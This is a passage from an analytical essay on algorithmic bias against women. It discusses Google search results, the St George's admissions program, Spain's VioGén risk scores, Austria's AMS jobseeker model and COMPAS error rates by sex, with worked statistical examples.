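The campaign's designers wanted to show how sexist public opinion still was. Noble objects that this puts all the blame on the people who search and none on the search engine. She argues that search results depend on what users click and what advertisers will pay for, so they serve Google's business before the people they describe. "Google Search is an advertising company, not a reliable information company", she writes. Advertisers could pay to appear beside results for "black girls", and Google did not block explicit material from its advertising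 program until 2014.

She adds that popularity is a poor basis for ranking information about minorities. If most people who search for "black girls" are not Black girls, other people's clicks determine how the girls appear. The girls can do little about it, and a girl who never searches for the phrase adds nothing to the ranking. Women were also a minority in the car loan data, but a woman who repaid her loan at least added something true about women to the bank's records.

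Noble's evidence of what Google showed is much stronger than her evidence of why. Her screenshots record what was on the page on particular days. She could see which results were adverts but not how Google ranked the others, and she says that outsiders cannot know what influences a proprietary design. The top result for "black girls" was unpaid, so payment explains the adverts beside it but doesn't directly explain the result, which may owe more to clicks or to the skill of pornographic sites in attracting them. Her broader point is that Google chose to rank pages in a way that produced this result and could have chosen differently, and that doesn't depend on exactly how much each factor contributed.

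Whether these results can be checked against an outcome depends on the target. If the target is what people will click after typing "black girls", the clicks are an outcome, and a page of pornography may have been an accurate prediction. But there is no outcome to check if the target is the best information about Black girls. Noble asks, "Is this the best information? For whom?" A girl looking for something to do at the weekend and a man looking for pornography would answer differently, and more data about clicks would not show whose answer should count.

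The suggested searches are similar. Google's records could show whether many people had really typed "women should be slaves". If they had, the suggestion was accurate as a report of popular searches, and it would still be reasonable to object to showing it to everyone who typed the first two words. (Pictures of people in an occupation are easier to check, because employment statistics give a figure to compare them with.)

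By August 2012, pornography no longer dominated the search results for "black girls". Noble had criticised those results in a magazine article earlier that year, though she can't say whether it influenced the change. Searches for Latina and Asian girls still produced sexualised results. She concludes that such results are "not just a glitch in the system" and that racism and sexism are fundamental to how the web works.

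Noble connects search results for Black girls to old American stereotypes of Black women as sexual objects, which differ from the stereotypes of Black men and of white women. Her argument is therefore more specific than a complaint about racism plus one about sexism. A check that compared all women with all men, or all Black people with all white people, could miss such a problem. Noble does not measure how much worse Black girls fared than others, and she found that by 2013 searches for white girls also returned results that commercialised or sexualised them or treated them as curiosities. She reads a few pages of results closely rather than counting a large sample, so her examples establish that the problem existed but not how common it was.

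### Broussard and Benjamin on ordinary design

Broussard and Benjamin hold views close to Noble's that these are not glitches. In *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), Broussard criticises the belief that technical solutions are always better than others. Part of this belief can be checked where outcomes are known, by comparing the program's errors with those of the people who used to do the job. St George's thought it had made such a comparison in 1979, but it had only measured how closely the program matched the people.

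In *More Than a Glitch* (2023), Broussard distinguishes mathematical fairness from social fairness. New York City's bias audits illustrate the difference, because they can show that a tool is mathematically fair, with nearly equal selection rates, but not whether an employer should use it at all.

She also objects to systems that store gender as a fixed binary. This objection concerns a record, which can be checked by asking the person it describes. A database that allows only two values and lets nobody change them will be wrong about some people from the start.

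Benjamin argues in *Race After Technology* (2019) that bias results from ordinary design rather than from malfunction. One of her cases is Beauty AI, a beauty contest judged by algorithms. A critic could alter the skin colour in a photograph and see whether the score changed, or find out whose faces the designers had used as examples of beauty. Either check might give good reason to call the contest biased, but neither would show who should have won.

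Calling a biased result in such a contest a malfunction would also be odd, because a program built to give high marks to faces like the ones its designers chose is working when it does so. The admissions program at St George's illustrates Benjamin's point even more clearly, because Franglen adjusted it until it behaved like the selectors, and it continued to do so for years.

### Whether bias is more than inaccuracy

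The search results are the simplest support for the claim the four authors share. A system can predict clicks well and still give a degrading answer to a child's question, because clicks were the wrong thing to predict. Predicting clicks more accurately might even make the answer worse.

O'Neil describes another way for a biased system to look accurate, in which a score helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. Some employers use credit scores to choose whom to hire, so a person with a low score may fail to get a job, fall behind on her bills and end up with an even lower score. As an invented example, suppose a score gives a group of women a 20% chance of default when the real chance is 10%. Employers turn many of them down because of the score, and the lack of wages raises the group's default rate to 20%. A calibration check would find that the predicted rate matched the actual rate,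 even though the score's error caused half of the defaults.

An investigator can sometimes detect this, for example by comparing women whose employers saw the score with similar women whose employers did not. The loop is therefore a reason to improve the check, and evidence can still bear on the question. But O'Neil also argues that some accurate information is unfair to use at all. She objects to reoffending scores that take account of a prisoner's family and neighbourhood, and says that giving these any weight is unreasonable. She thinks courts should judge people "by what we do, not by who we are". Outcomes could not refute this view, since she would hold it even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

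Bias is more than inaccuracy, but it is easy to take this point too far. Much of the force of O'Neil's book comes from plain mistakes made by algorithms. Wysocki's story is troubling because she seems to have been a good teacher, and Behm's because he might have been a good employee. If the scores had been right about them, O'Neil could still have objected to the secrecy and the lack of any appeal, but fewer readers would have been shocked.

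Inaccuracy is also the easier charge to prove. When a lender overestimates women's risk, its own records can show the error, and the lender can't dismiss the criticism as a difference in values. A critic who calls every objectionable system "biased" without saying which kind of bias she means loses this advantage.

### Whether algorithms are easier to repair than people

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg are more optimistic than the four authors. They argue that bias is easier to measure and repair in an algorithm than in a person. A researcher can rerun a program in seconds with only the applicant's sex changed, but can't do the same with a human selector, who will remember the first application or suspect a test.

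St George's is good evidence for their side. Collier needed only a few minutes and one applicant's form to show that the program discriminated. According to IEEE Spectrum, discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and this school was caught only because it had written its prejudices into a program. Lowry and Macpherson add that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. They acknowledge that these shares are hard to interpret because nobody knew who had applied to each school, but other schools may well have discriminated more without leaving anything to inspect.

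O'Neil's own account of prejudice among employers supports this point. Researchers in 2001 and 2002 had to send out 5,000 invented CVs to detect it, half with white-sounding names and half with African American-sounding names. The CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more replies. This was strong evidence about employers in general, but it didn't identify a rule that any particular employer could delete.

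She would probably accept much of this. In her book she calls for audits that treat a model as a black box, feeding it data and studying what comes out, and she wants the same kind of scrutiny for human decisions. She disagrees with the optimists mostly about who can carry out the audits and whether anyone will act on them.

The St George's case supports her here. Evans had raised concerns about the program in 1984, two years before Collier saw it, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. According to Collier, a senior committee had reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and found nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review some years later, at which Franglen assured the committee that the rules about names and birthplaces would have only a marginal effect. The bias came out because someone had left a door open, although anyone with access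 to the program could easily have measured the bias before then. The people with access either did not look or did not object.

Outsiders usually have even less information. O'Neil reports that Google has prohibited researchers from creating large numbers of fake profiles to test its search engine for bias. Noble similarly argues that teaching the public how algorithms work is not enough, because people still could not intervene in systems that private companies own.

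Scale is another part of O'Neil's answer. Employers had biases before they had software, but those biases varied between companies, so an applicant rejected by one might do better at another. In an invented example, a woman applies to five employers, each with an even chance of rejecting her unfairly. If their prejudices are independent, the chance that all five reject her unfairly is 1 in 32. If all five use the same test, it is 1 in 2. Employers are no more biased on average, but far more women are unfairly rejected by all five. However, one repair to a shared test would help applicants to all five employers at once, so which effect matters more depends on whether the repair is made.

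O'Neil also argues that a model, unlike a person, doesn't change until an engineer changes it. If colleges had handed admissions to a model in the early 1960s, she writes, few women would be going to college now, because the model would have learned mostly from successful men. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces a related worry to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped build an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s. He thought that computers let large institutions entrench hierarchies they might otherwise have had to change.

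The 1960s example is less convincing than it looks because it assumes that colleges would have left the model alone for half a century. People who were willing to change their own admissions decisions would presumably have been willing to replace a model too. The human selectors at St George's were also still prejudiced in 1979, when Franglen finished the program that copied their prejudice. Still, a program can make an institution slower to notice that it should change. According to IEEE Spectrum, many of the staff regarded the admissions program as unquestionable and never asked how it distinguished between applicants.

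Even a quick fix may be narrow. After Google's results for "black girls" improved, searches for other girls still returned sexualised results. In 2016 a teenager's video showed that an image search for "three black teenagers" produced police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" produced wholesome pictures. Google treated this as an anomaly. One of the teenager's followers later found that the results for white teenagers now included a criminal and that the pictures of Black teenagers were more wholesome. Noble complains that Google denies responsibility for such results and then adjusts them without asking why they keep occurring.

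It is also hard to tell when a search engine has been fixed, because there is no correct page of results. This problem limits the optimists' argument and has little to do with secrecy or good will. A lender that overestimates women's risk of default can tell when it has fixed its model, because predicted and actual defaults will agree. The organisers of a beauty contest can make sure that skin colour doesn't affect the scores, but they still have to decide what counts as beautiful.

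Deleting the rules about sex and race at St George's would have been a real improvement and taken very little time. But it would not have removed the selectors' reason for marking women down, which was that they expected women to need time off for their families. Lowry and Macpherson responded to this concern by arguing that hospitals should provide childcare, which would also help nurses.

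## Checking that the recorded outcome is the true one

A lender checks its predictions against recorded outcomes, which may not match what happened. If staff recorded outcomes differently for women than for men, every error rate calculated from those records will be wrong, usually without looking odd.

Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, describes three choices behind the data used to check predictions: which problem to solve, which cases to collect and how to label each one. His example is a public collection of 32,203 photographs for developing programs that find faces. One person drew boxes around the faces and two others checked them. If all three missed a face, a program that finds it is marked as making an error.

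A learning algorithm needs some outside standard to learn from. Jaton counts any such standard as a bias, so he calls a learning algorithm without bias "an oxymoron". Every learning algorithm is biased in that sense, but some standards are worse for women than others. The recorded outcome may describe something other than what the algorithm is meant to predict, or it may miss more women than men. People may have changed the outcome by responding to the prediction. The record may also be accurate but describe the results of discrimination.

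### Charges and crimes

A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a new crime, but its data usually contain only new arrests, charges or convictions. A charge is a proxy for a crime, since some people commit crimes without being caught and police sometimes charge innocent people.

Suppose a score puts 100 women and 100 men at the same risk, and police later charge 20 of each. The score would look equally accurate for both even if police charged half of the men who reoffended and only a third of the women (the numbers are invented and ignore wrongful charges). In that case 40 men and 60 women reoffended, so the score understated the women's risk relative to the men's. If police were instead more likely to charge women who reoffended, the score would overstate the women's relative risk. If they charged both at the same rate, the score would understate everyone's risk, but the comparison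 between women and men would be sound.

Investigators can test a proxy by finding a second measure of the same target that doesn't depend on the same people's decisions, then comparing that measure for women and men with equal scores. By comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were, researchers exposed the flaw in a US health algorithm that used cost in place of need. For crime, the second measure might be a confidential survey about offences. People lie in surveys, but their lies are unlikely to follow the same pattern as police decisions, so agreement between the survey and the proxy would be fairly good evidence that the proxy is sound. Without a second measure, investigators can still publish error rates if they describe them as error rates for charges rather than offences.

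### Illnesses that doctors miss

A record can also track the right outcome but miss it in more women than men. Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, mention the classic example of heart attacks, which doctors miss in women who lack the supposedly typical symptoms.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men have a disease, and that doctors have diagnosed 60 of the women and 90 of the men. A model finds exactly the diagnosed cases:

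| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Have a recorded diagnosis | 60 | 90 |
| Found by the model | 60 | 90 |
| Share of recorded cases found | 100% | 100% |
| Share of real cases found | 60% | 90% |

On paper the model is perfect for both sexes, but it misses 40 of the women and 10 of the men.

A better model would also score lower against the same records. If a model found the 60 diagnosed women and 20 of those the doctors missed, those 20 would count as false positives because the records list them as healthy. The model's precision for women would appear to be 75% instead of 100%, and a hospital that trusted its records would choose the worse model.

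To find out whether this is happening, researchers have to re-examine people recorded as healthy. Suppose the 200 patients come from a population of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, of whom 940 women and 910 men are recorded as healthy. If researchers draw 200 of each at random from those recorded as healthy and test them properly, they should find about nine ill women and two ill men. They must use a test that doesn't repeat the original mistake. If the doctors missed women because they relied on a checklist of men's symptoms, the same checklist would probably miss them again. Random samples are also a remedy when a system never records some outcomes at all.

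An easier check is to see whether women listed as healthy later die of the disease more often than men listed as healthy. This is weaker evidence, because the disease may progress differently in women.

### VioGén and the effect of protection

Sometimes people's response to a prediction changes the outcome. The response can make the prediction come true, as in O'Neil's example of people who lose jobs because of their credit scores. A hospital could also do this by giving up on patients with a high predicted risk of death. If people instead act on a warning and prevent the event, the prediction turns out false.

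This makes it hard to check VioGén, which police in most of Spain have used since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, VioGén scores the risk that he will attack her again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes how it worked from 2019. An officer interviewed the woman and marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The program added up the weights of the indicators present and used the total to place her at one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and a 2014 study found that they kept the program's level in 95% of cases.

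Police give a woman round-the-clock protection at the extreme risk level, but mostly follow-up calls at the low level. Every victim in VioGén is a woman, so there is no error rate for men to use as a comparison. The concern is that the system underestimates the danger to some women and leaves them without protection.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gives the most direct evidence. The reporters found the VioGén scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. One of them was Stefany González Escarraman, who went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. Her risk was rated negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing that score and her husband's lack of a criminal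 record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. Her family won a case against the state in 2020.

Eticas had earlier studied 126 women who had reported violence and whose partners or former partners killed them between 2009 and 2019. Of these women, 71 (56%) had no protection order. The auditors never saw any VioGén scores. They treated the lack of an order as a sign that VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low, but judges decide whether to grant orders and can disagree with the score.

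Two later cases show how badly Eticas's method can misclassify women. Lobna Hemid had a low score but won a restraining order in 2022, weeks before her husband killed her. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes Lina, a woman in Benalmádena who had a medium score in January 2025 and was refused an order. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and police arrested her former partner. Eticas's method would count Hemid as a woman whose danger VioGén had detected, and Lina as one whose danger it had missed.

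For the same reason, Eticas's finding that women without children received lower scores is weak. The evidence is that 6 of 21 women without children had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 women with children. With so few women in the first group, a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

#### What the authorities replied

The interior ministry said that the risk scores given to women who were later killed do not give an accurate picture of VioGén. Some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. It also said that homicide is too rare to predict well, and that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because Eticas had no access to the data.

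He is right about the audit's main weakness, but the ministry is responsible for it. Eticas had asked for the data and offered a free, confidential audit. The ministry also declined to give the New York Times the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment.

The fall in repeat attacks is encouraging but doesn't show how much VioGén contributed. Policing and the law changed over the same years. If women also became more willing to report less severe violence, the average case would have become less dangerous even if VioGén had no effect. The figures also depend on women reporting a second attack. In the Spanish survey that Eticas cites, only 21.7% of women who had suffered such violence had reported it.

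#### Why the rates are hard to read

VioGén's scores can be informative even though 55 of the 98 women killed had been classified as facing little risk. In 2024, 83% of active cases were classified that way, so scores unrelated to risk would have put about 81 of the 98 women in that group. If the mix of cases was similar throughout the period, women at the higher levels were killed at almost four times the rate of the others. This is only a rough estimate, since the 83% describes one date and the killings span more than a decade.

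The ministry's point about rarity is also sound. In 2019 it added a second scale meant to predict homicide. The developers reported that this scale flagged 84% of the women who were killed and 40% of the others, and that 19% of the women it flagged had been killed. Those figures are consistent only if about a tenth of the women in their sample had been killed. Among all women assessed by VioGén, the rate is about 3 in 10,000. Applied to all 814,000 women, the scale would flag about 326,000, including 207 of the 247 who were killed. Police could not give that many women serious protection, and only about 1 in 1,600 of those flagged would be killed.

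Protection makes the rates for higher scores especially misleading. Suppose that, without protection, 40 of 100 high-risk women and 14 of 100 low-risk women would be attacked again. The police protect the high-risk women, and only 10 of them are attacked. The records now show a 10% rate at the high level and 14% at the low level, so the score appears to have ranked the women backwards. A model trained on these records might predict a lower risk when a case involves threats or weapons.

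The rates at the two lowest risk levels are easier to interpret, because those women got little protection. According to the ministry, about 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% at the low level reported being harmed again. The rate is higher at the low level, as it should be, but 14% is a lot for a risk that the police call low. The labels also partly depend on police resources. Eticas explains that the developers chose the cut-off points to miss few dangerous cases, but also to match the number of women at each level to the resources available.

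An experiment to measure what protection achieves would have to deny it to some women at random, which would be indefensible. A researcher could instead compare women just below and just above a cut-off point. In an earlier version of the questionnaire, a total of up to 21.886 counted as low and a higher total as medium, so women with totals of 21 and 23 were in nearly the same danger but got different protection. If repeat attacks drop sharply just above the cut-off, the drop is an estimate of what protection achieves for women near it. The researcher would need to use the program's original totals, before any officer raised the level.

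Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that Spain has a "postcode lottery" for restraining orders, with some courts much more likely than others to grant them. Researchers could also study how much the orders help by comparing women who have equal scores but live in districts that grant orders at different rates. The ministry has rarely given academics the data for such work.

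#### VioGén now

Spain moved to VioGén 2 in October 2024, and a new protocol took effect in July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The protocol abolished the negligible level, according to a guide by the trade union CCOO. "Low" is now the bottom of four levels and presumably includes many women who would once have been rated negligible, so newer figures for low-risk women can't be compared directly with older ones. The Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, has asked for a review of the questionnaires because three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 had a low rating.

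Europa Press' *Interior detecta en VioGén 106.549 casos activos de víctimas de violencia* (2026) reported in September that 21 of VioGén's 106,549 active cases were at the extreme level. Sánchez's *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (2026) reported that in November a transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to release VioGén's technical incidents. These incidents are software faults, not wrong scores.

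On 1 December 2026, Spain's acting interior minister announced a new risk assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). By then, partners or former partners had killed at least 50 women in Spain that year. Borraz (2026) writes in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry prepared the new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government will have to introduce them. Killings alone can't show which factors are useful, because a factor that is common among women who were killed may be just as common among women who were not.

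### The Austrian employment service

An outcome can be real, accurately recorded and unaffected by the score, and still result from discrimination. Austria's employment service, the AMS, built a model that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work from what had happened to earlier jobseekers. The AMS planned to sort people into three groups. The high group had at least a 66% chance of three months' work within the next seven months, and the low group had less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. Everyone else was in the middle group, where the AMS meant to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training.

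*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) discusses a formula that the model's developers had published. Being a woman had a coefficient of −0.14, and caring responsibilities, which were counted only for women, had a coefficient of −0.15. The coefficient was −0.70 for being 50 or older and −0.67 for a health impairment. The coefficients are added to the logarithm of the odds of finding work. If the model predicts a 50% chance for a man, it predicts 46.5% for an otherwise identical woman, or 43% if she also has caring responsibilities.

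Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended the model as an accurate description of the labour market. On this view, the AMS did not create women's disadvantage, and leaving it out of the model would only make their chances look better than they were. Critics objected that the model lowered each woman's predicted chances because of past discrimination against women, which could affect the help she received.

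Comparing predictions with outcomes would show whether the −0.14 is accurate, but not why women found less work. Employers may have preferred men, or women may have had less access to childcare or looked for different jobs. A field experiment with matching applications from women and men could show whether discrimination explains part of the outcome. The experiment would have to cover the jobs in question, because employers slightly favoured women in the experiments that Wang and colleagues drew on.

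Whether a lower score harms a woman also depends on where she is on the scale. A man with exactly a 66% chance would be in the high group. Under the published formula, an otherwise identical woman would have a 63% chance, or 59% if she had caring responsibilities. Either score would put her in the middle group, where she would get more support. Near the bottom of the scale, a similar deduction could move her into the low group, where she would lose that support.

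The AMS arguably chose the wrong thing to predict. To spend a training budget well, it needed to know how much training would improve each person's chances of finding work. A person's chances without training are a poor guide to that, because someone with a 30% chance might benefit enormously or not at all.

The Austrian court case was about data protection and did not settle whether the coefficient for women was discriminatory. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, before its planned national launch, and a federal court lifted the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision and sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether the score influenced counsellors so much that the system was in effect making automated decisions. The same question arises in Spain, where officers almost always accept the risk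 level VioGén assigns.

### Judging a model by its usefulness

Starke and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating the labels in medical data as objective truth and instead judge a model by whether it makes patients better. They point out that many conditions have no definitive test. Doctors diagnose schizophrenia, for example, using a set of agreed criteria that have changed over time.

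The proposal draws on the philosopher William James, who held that calling an idea true and calling it useful "mean exactly the same thing". Starke and colleagues prefer Hasok Chang's modern version, in which a statement is true in a given situation if people need it for a coherent activity, one whose steps work together to achieve its aim. Chang thinks truth in this sense still depends on reality, because wishful thinking won't make a treatment work.

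To decide whether a program should use a characteristic such as ethnicity or sex, developers would build one version that uses it and another that does not, then compare how patients in each group fare after treatment. For example, lupus, an autoimmune disease, is more common in women, so a version that uses a patient's sex may diagnose women better. If both women and men fare better with that version, developers should choose it.

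The invented disease shows why judging models by patients' survival is attractive. Suppose that everyone with the disease dies without treatment and that treatment saves half. The model that matches the records finds 60 of the ill women, and treatment saves 30 of them. The model with the supposed false positives finds 80, and treatment saves 40. The second model is better, even though it scores worse against the records.

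But suppose doctors ignore both models' warnings about women. Then neither model saves any women, and the two are equally useless, even though one still finds 20 more who are ill. A hospital that looked only at usefulness might scrap the better model when it should be addressing its doctors' behaviour. Usefulness depends on both the model and what people do with it, which is also the difficulty with VioGén.

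Records of treatment outcomes can also be biased. If doctors take women's pain less seriously, they may record a woman as recovered when she is not. Starke and colleagues accept that usefulness is hard to measure and that patients should have a say in what counts as useful. Records of deaths are fairly reliable, but for many conditions the proposal replaces one doubtful record with another.

They also anticipate the objection that a model could be useful to most patients while harming a minority. They propose evaluating each group separately and possibly giving priority to the worst off, following the philosopher John Rawls. This is sensible, but it means usefulness alone isn't enough to choose between a model that is better for women and one that is better for men.

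The proposal is less convincing as a definition of truth. A woman with an untreatable disease has it whether or not the diagnosis helps her. A follower of Chang could reply that the diagnosis is still useful, perhaps because it spares her pointless tests, but it would be correct even if it were useless. Starke and colleagues themselves use the word "misdiagnosis" for American doctors' tendency to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, and say that the diagnoses of mood disorders given to similar white patients are arguably correct. This most naturally reads as a claim about what was wrong with the patients, regardless of how well treatment worked.

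Their proposal is best taken as advice about which model to use. It is good advice where labels are doubtful and the results of treatment are easier to observe. It also suits the AMS, which could have checked whether women found more work when counsellors used its scores.

### Checks to make before calculating an error rate

1. **Compare the definitions.** The investigator writes down the target next to the exact rule for recording it. For VioGén, the target is "he attacks her again" and the record is closer to "she reports another attack".
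2. **Follow a case into the data.** Each outcome reaches the database through a series of people, such as a patient who seeks help, a doctor who orders a test and a clerk who enters the result. At each step, women may be more likely than men to drop out.
3. **Re-examine some of the negatives.** A random sample of women and men without a recorded outcome shows how many the record missed, provided that the new test is independent of the old one.
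4. **Find out what people did with the score.** The data should include the original score, any change to it, the action taken and the dates. Otherwise nobody can separate a false alarm from a successful intervention.
5. **Ask who produced the outcome.** A tumour grows regardless of what an employer thinks of women, but a job offer does not. If other people's decisions produced the outcome, an accurate prediction may be repeating their prejudice.

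Often some of these checks will be impossible. The investigator can then work out how wrong the record would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a model finds 54 of 60 women with a recorded disease (90%) and 72 of 90 men (80%), so it seems to work better for women. Suppose doctors also missed 10 men with the disease, and the model finds none of the cases doctors missed. Its real rate for men is then 72%, and its rate for women is lower still if doctors missed more than 15 women. If doctors could plausibly have missed 40 women, the recorded rates are little evidence that the model works better for women.

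## Choosing the error measure: reoffending scores for women and men

An investigator who trusts the outcome records still has to decide which error rate to compare, and the choice can reverse the conclusion about bias. COMPAS, the US reoffending score, wrongly flags women and men at almost exactly the same rate, but women with high scores are much less likely to face a new charge than men with high scores.

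The evidence comes from Broward County, Florida, which uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and software from a company then called Northpointe turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new charge within two years. All the rates below are therefore rates of new charges, which are a proxy for new crimes.

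ProPublica's main finding was that, among defendants with no new charge, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Four researchers, including Corbett-Davies and Goel, replied in the Washington Post that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The results are reversed for women and men, with ProPublica's measure showing little difference and the researchers' measure showing a gap.

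### The counts for women and men

*Fairness by Gender*, part of computer scientist Allen Downey's course Elements of Data Science, uses ProPublica's method to compare women and men. It counts anyone who scores 5 or more as flagged.

| Men | New charge | No new charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,732 | 994 | 2,726 |
| Not flagged | 1,021 | 2,072 | 3,093 |
| Total | 2,753 | 3,066 | 5,819 |

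| Women | New charge | No new charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 303 | 288 | 591 |
| Not flagged | 195 | 609 | 804 |
| Total | 498 | 897 | 1,395 |

Each rate is one count divided by the right total:

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2,753 / 5,819 = 47.3% | 498 / 1,395 = 35.7% |
| False positive rate | 994 / 3,066 = 32.4% | 288 / 897 = 32.1% |
| False negative rate | 1,021 / 2,753 = 37.1% | 195 / 498 = 39.2% |
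| Precision | 1,732 / 2,726 = 63.5% | 303 / 591 = 51.3% |
| Accuracy | 3,804 / 5,819 = 65.4% | 912 / 1,395 = 65.4% |

Women and men who had no new charge were equally likely to have been flagged. But almost half of the flagged women had no new charge, compared with just over a third of the flagged men. Accuracy was the same for both sexes to a tenth of a percentage point, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed this difference.

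Both sides of the argument about race would have to reverse their conclusions about COMPAS if they applied the same tests to gender. Critics who call it unfair to Black defendants because of its false positive rates ought to call it fair to women. Its defenders argue that a score means the same for Black and white defendants, so they ought to admit that it doesn't mean the same for women and men.

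### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects these measures. Writing p for the base rate, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting the wrongly flagged people in two ways. If a share p of a group will have a new charge, the score correctly flags 1 − FNR of them, or p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correctly flagged person, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people. With a precision (PPV) of 75%, for example, that is 25/75, or one wrong flag for every three right ones. Multiplying this ratio by the correctly flagged share gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share with no new charge, then gives the false positive rate.

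With the Broward figures, the formula gives:

- **Men:** 0.898 × 0.574 × 0.629 = 0.324
- **Women:** 0.555 × 0.950 × 0.608 = 0.321

The first factor depends only on the base rate and is much smaller for women. The third is nearly the same for both sexes. The false positive rates can then match only if the second factor is much larger for women, which means precision is lower for women.

If women instead had the men's precision but kept their own false negative rate, their false positive rate would be 0.555 × 0.574 × 0.608, or 19%, against 32% for men. When base rates differ, at least one of the three measures has to differ too, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or flags no one who reoffends.

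Nearly all of the precision gap comes from women's lower base rate. If women had the same two error rates as men, the formula would put their precision at 51.9%, barely above the actual 51.3%.

### Whether the same score means the same risk

Unequal precision does not prove that a score overstates women's risk. Precision is an average over everyone above the threshold, and some of them may be far above it. Suppose a court has perfectly correct risk estimates and flags everyone with a risk of at least 50%. Of 100 flagged women, 80 have a risk of 50% and 20 have a risk of 80%, so 56 will have a new charge. The 100 flagged men are split evenly between the two levels, so 65 will. The court has treated equal risks equally, but its precision is 9 points lower for women. (Chouldechova treats equal precision as a consequence of calibration. That holds for people with one particular score, but not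 always for everyone above a threshold.)

Comparing women and men who have the same score shows whether the score overstates the risk for either group. Elements of Data Science finds that women were less likely than men to have a new charge at each of the ten COMPAS scores. Women's scores were one to two points higher than those of men with the same actual risk. ProPublica had noticed the problem in 2016, estimating that 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men.

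ProPublica also compared women with men of similar age, race, criminal record and current charge who had the same outcome over the next two years. The women were 19.4% more likely to get a medium or high score. This is compatible with equal false positive rates overall if the women had shorter records or were otherwise lower-risk and so should have had fewer false flags than the men.

COMPAS ranks women by risk of reoffending about as well as it ranks men, with an AUC of 0.69 for women and 0.71 for men. Its main fault is that its scores are too high for women as a group, as the sex-blind lender's scores are for its female customers.

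### The cost of equal precision

A court could give women and men the same precision by using a different threshold for each. Elements of Data Science calculates that the thresholds would have to be about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. (COMPAS scores are whole numbers, so these are interpolations.) The false positive rate would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the false negative rate 31% for men and 74% for women. Applied to the people in the data, those rates give roughly these counts:

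| | Threshold of 5 for everyone | Equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Women wrongly flagged | 288 | 80 |
| Women missed | 195 | 370 |
| Men wrongly flagged | 994 | 1,200 |
| Men missed | 1,021 | 850 |

The total number of mistakes hardly changes. About 200 wrong flags move from women to men, and about 170 missed cases move from men to women. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the court does with the flags, but a court that wanted to flag most of the women who would have a new charge could not accept the change.

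Equal precision also requires a bigger gap between the thresholds than treating equal risks equally would. Women's scores are one or two points too high relative to men's, but these thresholds are more than three points apart. The invented court above shows why. Fewer women have very high risks, so the court has to set their threshold at a much higher level of risk than the men's to bring up the average risk of the women above it.

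Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex if it helps, and then applying the same risk threshold to everyone. Precision and error rates can then differ between women and men. In Broward, this policy would mean raising the score threshold for women by a point or two. Fewer low-risk women would be flagged, and the increase in missed women who go on to have a new charge would be considerably smaller.

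### How much of the gap could be chance

Women are only a fifth of the people in the data, so their rates are less certain than men's. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a share s of n people is the square root of s × (1 − s)/n. For women's precision, it is the square root of 0.513 × 0.487/591, or 2.1 percentage points. For men's, it is 0.9 points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.25 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, or 4.4 points.

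The precision gap is therefore 12 points, give or take 4, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The false positive rates differ by 0.3 points, give or take 3.5. The observed rates are almost equal, but the true rates could differ by three or four points in either direction.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate for women. Data on ten times as many men would reduce the margin of error on the precision gap only from 4.4 points to 4.1, while data on twice as many women would reduce it to 3.4.

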